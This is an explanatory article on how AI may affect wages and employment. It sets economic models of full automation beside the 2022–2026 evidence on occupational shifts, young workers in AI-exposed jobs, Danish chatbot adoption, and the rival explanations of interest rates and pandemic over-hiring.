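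Wages stay above zero in this world because computing power is still scarce. A worker whose job would take 100 units of computing to replace can earn at most the value of those 100 units. That ceiling stays fixed while the economy grows, so labour's share of income tends towards zero.

Restrepo, who sits on an advisory council at Anthropic, also proves that total wages never fall below their level before AGI if computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. Otherwise, a group of workers could do better by setting up their own economy without AI. But "before AGI" here means an economy with no computing power at all, which corresponds to the wage of 1 in the table. If earlier machines have already raised today's wages to 2.3, wages could fall by more than half without contradicting his proof. The guarantee fails if people need land or minerals that the AI economy can outbid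 them for, and Korinek and Suh find that such bottlenecks can deepen the fall in wages.

A further objection is that people and machines may never be perfect substitutes. *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* gives an example in which the economy could run without any workers, yet wages keep rising as capital grows, though labour's share of income is low. Wages rise because people still add something that machines don't, which could happen if customers go on preferring a human nurse or musician. Korinek and Suh reach a similar result by assuming that society reserves some jobs for people, such as priests and judges. With enough of these "nostalgic" jobs, wages keep growing even though machines could do all the work.

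The path to this limit depends on what constrains automation. If the constraint is computing power, Restrepo finds that machines take over tasks gradually and workers have time to move. If the constraint is knowing how to automate each task, wages for a task can drop suddenly when someone learns how to automate it, while people whose tasks can't yet be automated earn a large temporary premium.

The occupational distribution settles in Restrepo's limit because the amount of computing needed for each kind of work stops changing. People who compete with machines do whatever work saves the most computing power, and the others do supplementary work that isn't worth automating. A surgeon might then earn less than a gardener if surgery turns out to need less computing than gardening.

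## What employment data show about generative AI

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Four years later, the US unemployment rate was 4.0%, down from 4.5% in November 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). About 1.9 million people had been out of work for 27 weeks or more, or 28% of the unemployed and 1.1% of the labour force.

Unemployment fell over the year because the labour force shrank, as Rainey described, and the number of people with jobs didn't rise. Still, the totals show no sign of sudden, widespread displacement. Because unemployment can stay low while work shifts between occupations, researchers have looked for AI's effects in the mix of occupations and in the careers of particular groups.

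### Has the mix of occupations changed?

The index of dissimilarity measures how much the mix of occupations has changed between two dates. It adds up the changes in each occupation's share of employment, ignoring plus and minus signs, and halves the total:

D = ½ Σᵢ |later shareᵢ − earlier shareᵢ|

| Occupation | Earlier share | Later share | Size of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks | 30% | 24% | 6 points |
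| Care workers | 30% | 35% | 5 points |
| Builders | 40% | 41% | 1 point |

The changes add up to 12 percentage points, which counts each worker who switched twice, once in the occupation they left and once in the one they joined. Halving the total gives an index of 6%, the share of workers who would have to change occupation to restore the original mix.

The Budget Lab, a research centre at Yale, compares how the mix of occupations has changed since ChatGPT's release with how it changed when computers and the internet spread. Its researchers wrote for Brookings that if generative AI were automating jobs at scale, fewer people should be working in the jobs at greatest risk. In October 2025 they found that the mix was changing somewhat faster than in the past. Datamation's *AI Hasn’t Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds* reports that the difference was small and had begun before AI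 was in wide use. A later report, Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds*, also describes a modest effect similar to those of computers and the internet.

The lab's update of 14 October 2026 reached much the same result. According to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026), it found no connection between the lab's measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, and shifts in the occupational mix had still not clearly followed AI's arrival.

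This is good evidence against mass displacement, but the index can miss smaller changes. It stays at zero if every occupation loses a tenth of its jobs, and it barely moves if employers only hire fewer young people. Suppose exposed occupations employ 40% of the workforce, with equal numbers at every age from 22 to 65. All newcomers start at 22, and for four years employers in these occupations hire a fifth fewer of them. The occupations are then missing a fifth of the workers in 4 of their 44 age groups, or 1.8% of all their workers. Even if all the missing people find work in other occupations, the index rises by only 0.7 percentage points.

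### Young workers in exposed occupations

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) looked for such a change in records from ADP, which runs payrolls for about one in six American workers (Fortune, 2026). Their sample covers millions of people at tens of thousands of firms. They sorted occupations into five groups, mainly by the exposure scores of Eloundou and colleagues, and tracked employment in each group by age.

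In the November 2025 version, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 6% since late 2022, while employment of older workers in those occupations had grown by 6% to 9%.

The best-known result, a 16% relative decline, comes from a stricter comparison. It sets young people in the most exposed occupations against those in the least exposed ones at the same firm in the same month. If a firm hires fewer people of every kind because sales are weak, both groups shrink together and the comparison is unaffected. For older workers, the estimates were much smaller and not statistically significant. (The paper's introduction gives the decline for young workers as 15 log points, which is about 14%.)

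*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), an August update, puts the gap at 19%. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Dividing 0.89 by 1.10 gives 0.81, a gap of 19%. This simpler comparison doesn't control for the firm, so the result isn't directly comparable with the earlier 16%. By the same measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025.

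The 19% gap could arise even if all of these young people had jobs. Suppose exposed and less exposed occupations each employ 1,000 young people, and 100 who would have entered the exposed ones go to the others instead. Employment is then 900 in the exposed occupations and 1,100 in the others, a gap of 18%, with nobody out of work. The real numbers look similar, though the two groups may not be the same size.

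Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that the gap comes mainly from reduced hiring of young people rather than from more of them leaving. It is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. Where AI mostly complements workers, employment is flat or rising. Young people's employment has weakened in work that depends on codified knowledge, the kind found in textbooks and written procedures, while experienced workers' employment has grown in work that depends on knowledge gained through practice.

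The update also weakened the evidence in some respects. After the team improved its data processing, the estimates that control for firms' overall hiring became more sensitive to technical choices. The gap shrinks after accounting for education, and it is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. Some of the differences began before generative AI was widely used. The team calls its results descriptive and doesn't claim to have measured AI's effect.

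### Danish employers that adopted chatbots

Exposure scores show where AI could be useful, but not which employers use it. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations, including software developers, accountants and office clerks. The latest survey, from late 2024, has answers from 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces. They linked the answers to official records of earnings, hours and occupations up to December 2024. They then compared chatbot users with similar non-users, before and after ChatGPT's release.

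Chatbot users earned more than non-users, but they had done so before chatbots existed. Using chatbots has since had almost no effect on their earnings or hours, and the data rule out an average effect larger than 2%. This was true even of people who used chatbots every day or said they saved more than an hour a day. Most users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks.

Young workers' employment also fell in several exposed Danish occupations, but no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use. Across the exposed occupations, young workers' share of employment fell by about 0.6 percentage points from about 8%. About 43% of workplaces encouraged chatbot use, and the data rule out an effect larger than 0.33 points at those workplaces. Chatbot adoption can therefore explain at most 0.14 points (0.43 × 0.33) of the decline, or less than a quarter.

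This is the most direct test so far of whether AI adoption caused the decline, and it suggests that most of the Danish decline had other causes. The records stop in 2024, when AI could do much less, so the test can't show whether this is still true in 2026. Employers might also stop hiring juniors because they expect AI to do that work later, whether or not they encourage chatbot use today. Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge that such anticipation would make their estimates too small.

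By December 2024, Danish chatbot users were working about 4% of a full-time job more in their newest occupation than non-users were, mainly because more of them had recently switched occupations. Many had moved into IT support or office work. The earnings of users who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes. Chatbots may have helped them qualify for the new work, or people may find chatbots most useful when a job is new. If chatbots did help, they may be making some occupations easier to enter, although office work is itself exposed to AI.

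### Interest rates and the timing of the decline

In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) argue that higher interest rates explain the American decline better than AI does. Both are economists at Google, which sells AI.

Iscenko and Curto Millet's main objection is that hiring fell too early for generative AI to explain it. Advertised vacancies in the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT's release and just as the Federal Reserve began to raise rates. Almost half of the fall in young people's employment in software and customer service had happened by June 2023, when few large companies could have reorganized their work around a chatbot. About 38% of workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations are in information, finance or professional services, compared with under 2% in the least exposed fifth. Iscenko and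 Curto Millet consider these sectors especially sensitive to the cost of capital.

A fall in hiring can reduce employment most among young workers, even if AI did not cause it. If an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65 and stops hiring for a year without dismissing anyone, the group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by a quarter, because its oldest members turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds arrive. Every other age group stays the same size, because workers from the next younger group replace those who leave. An ageing workforce therefore shows that hiring has fallen, as it did among telephone operators, but not why.

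Brynjolfsson and colleagues replied in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026). Using the data behind a 2020 study that Iscenko and Curto Millet had cited as support, they found that occupations more exposed to AI are, on average, less sensitive to interest rates. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates but hardly exposed to AI. Young people's employment also fell more in the most exposed occupations, whether or not those occupations were sensitive to rates. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that their reply is limited because the data use broad occupational groups and don't separate young workers from older ones.

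They partly agreed with their critics about timing. In the comparison within firms, the decline becomes significant only in 2024, and they think other causes explain at least part of the earlier fall. AI therefore can't account for all of the 19% gap, which starts from November 2022. But the gap has kept widening long after interest rates peaked, which high rates don't easily explain. AI is a much more plausible cause of the decline since 2024 than of the earlier decline.

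### Over-hiring, remote work and the choice of measure

Many companies, especially in technology, hired too many people during the pandemic and later cut back. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap remains when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations. They also point out that by November 2022, young workers in exposed occupations had lost their pandemic gains relative to their peers, so the later decline took them below their pre-pandemic level.

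Over-hiring is harder to rule out for white-collar work as a whole. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) estimates that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if growth had continued at its 2005–2019 pace. It attributes the shortfall to workers never being hired, and says that high interest rates and the end of the hiring boom may have contributed. The estimate depends on the earlier trend, which might have slowed anyway. But white-collar employment has also fallen by about 700,000 jobs since April 2023, a decline measured without reference to that trend, while the rest of the economy gained 4.4 million jobs.

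Remote work could also make junior workers less attractive to hire, because they learn less without colleagues nearby. The gap remains after Brynjolfsson and colleagues control for remote work.

The choice of exposure measure seems to matter less for comparing groups of occupations than for counting exposed workers, because grouping occupations requires only a ranking. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found similar gaps with alternative measures. The choice of workers to study matters more. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review from the Stanford economics institute SIEPR, uses an older exposure measure and covers all ages. It reports that unemployment had risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points in the most exposed fifth of occupations and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth. But official statistics classify unemployed people by their last job, so these figures leave out graduates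 who have never had one.

### Layoffs that employers attribute to AI

Companies increasingly mention AI when they announce layoffs, but SIEPR reports that both labour economists and industry leaders are sceptical that AI is the cause. Some firms seem to be freeing up cash to invest in AI, and others are reversing their pandemic hiring. If a company dismisses accountants to pay for data centres, it has in a sense cut those jobs because of AI, but AI has not taken over the accountants' work, and the company may need accountants again later.

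Layoff announcements can understate or overstate AI's role. Amazon made large job cuts while investing heavily in AI, but attributed them to an effort to reduce bureaucracy, according to Fortune (2026). Other employers may blame AI because that sounds better to investors than weak sales.

Counts of AI layoffs also miss vacancies that firms leave unfilled, because there is no layoff to announce. Occupations have usually shrunk this way. According to SIEPR, human resources executives say that AI's effects are clearer in merged roles and avoided hiring. The *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (2026), by Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, uses unemployment insurance claims instead of company statements. But graduates who haven't yet been hired generally can't claim, so the tracker should detect dismissals better than a fall in hiring.

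### Graduates and students

Unemployment among recent American graduates reached 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years, according to SIEPR. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, checked whether it jumped in June, July and August 2026, when many new graduates were looking for work. They found no jump compared with earlier summers or with changes among older graduates and young people without degrees. A broader measure that included people who wanted a job but weren't recorded as unemployed was nearly two points higher, but it also showed no significant increase that summer.

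A Census Bureau working paper, *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), reports that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points among graduates in the subjects most exposed to AI. Their earnings fell by 13%, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors.

The two studies are compatible. Fairlie and Wu averaged across all fields of study, and a computer science graduate who takes a job in a shop isn't counted as unemployed. Her loss shows up as lower pay, much as it did for the young women who took restaurant jobs when the telephone exchanges stopped hiring.

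Enrolment in American computer science programmes fell in autumn 2026, which fits the planning models' prediction that newcomers avoid a threatened occupation. But students may instead be reacting to the trouble recent graduates have had, without forecasting demand in 2030, when this year's first-year students will finish. They could be turning away at the wrong time, since advertised vacancies for software developers grew faster than those for other occupations in the year to mid-2026, according to SIEPR.

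The fall in enrolment will make later employment figures harder to interpret. If fewer young people work as programmers in 2030, one reason may be that fewer trained for it. *On-the-job Learning and Automation in Career Paths* (Gaur, 2026) presents a model in which changes in first career choices reduce automation's effect on relative wages, because fewer people compete for the affected jobs. But in the same model, automating one occupation can lead to more automation further up the career ladder. One likely reason is that fewer people gain the experience that senior jobs require, so employers have more to gain from automating those jobs.

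### Employment or pay?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues find little difference in base pay between exposed and less exposed occupations in the ADP data. This fits the network model, which has fixed wages, better than the planning models. However, base pay excludes bonuses and shares, and employers rarely cut the salaries of existing employees, so a fall in demand could take years to show up in base pay.

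*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) compares 321 occupations between 2015 and 2025, using records of what people do with Anthropic's Claude. After 2023, real wage growth was 6.7% lower in highly exposed occupations, with no detectable effect on employment. Edlich and Slok estimate the total loss at $28 billion a year for 5.8 million workers. This is about $4,800 per worker, so the 6.7% seems to refer to the level of pay rather than its growth rate.

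Edlich and Slok's results for particular groups are hard to believe. They estimate that service workers' wage growth fell by 24.3%, while top earners saw no significant change. A loss of that size in about two years should be obvious in other wage data. Low-paid workers also got unusually large raises just after the pandemic, and the end of those raises could look like an effect of AI. Both work for Apollo, an investment company, and Slok has argued elsewhere that the weak job market for young workers reflects low hiring in general. For now, the evidence that employment has changed before pay is stronger, but it comes mostly from one payroll company.

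### Signs of spillovers

Nobody has yet shown that AI is crowding displaced workers into low-risk occupations such as childcare and electrical work, as the network model predicts.

The slightly larger rise in unemployment in the least exposed occupations would fit the prediction, but it would also fit high interest rates, which hurt construction. The 10% growth in young people's employment in less exposed occupations suggests that some newcomers have gone there instead. To show crowding, researchers would also have to find that these newcomers made it harder for others to get those jobs, or held down their pay.

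Smith (2026) found in *Men Are Experiencing More Job Growth Than Women in AI-Exposed Occupations* that men's employment in the most exposed occupations has grown faster than women's, mainly because of workers without a bachelor's degree. Men and women do different jobs within these occupations and may have different alternatives, but employment totals can't show which workers changed occupations or where they went.

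Following displaced workers would be a better test, but there may be few to follow so far. In Denmark, people already working at employers that adopted chatbots were no more likely than others to have changed occupation by the end of 2024. In the United States, most of the change seems to affect people whom employers never hired. These people have no previous job in the exposed occupation, so researchers have to estimate what they would otherwise have done. The Census Bureau paper does this by comparing graduates in different subjects. If employers begin to dismiss many experienced workers, researchers will be able to trace where they go more easily, because their old occupations will be on record.
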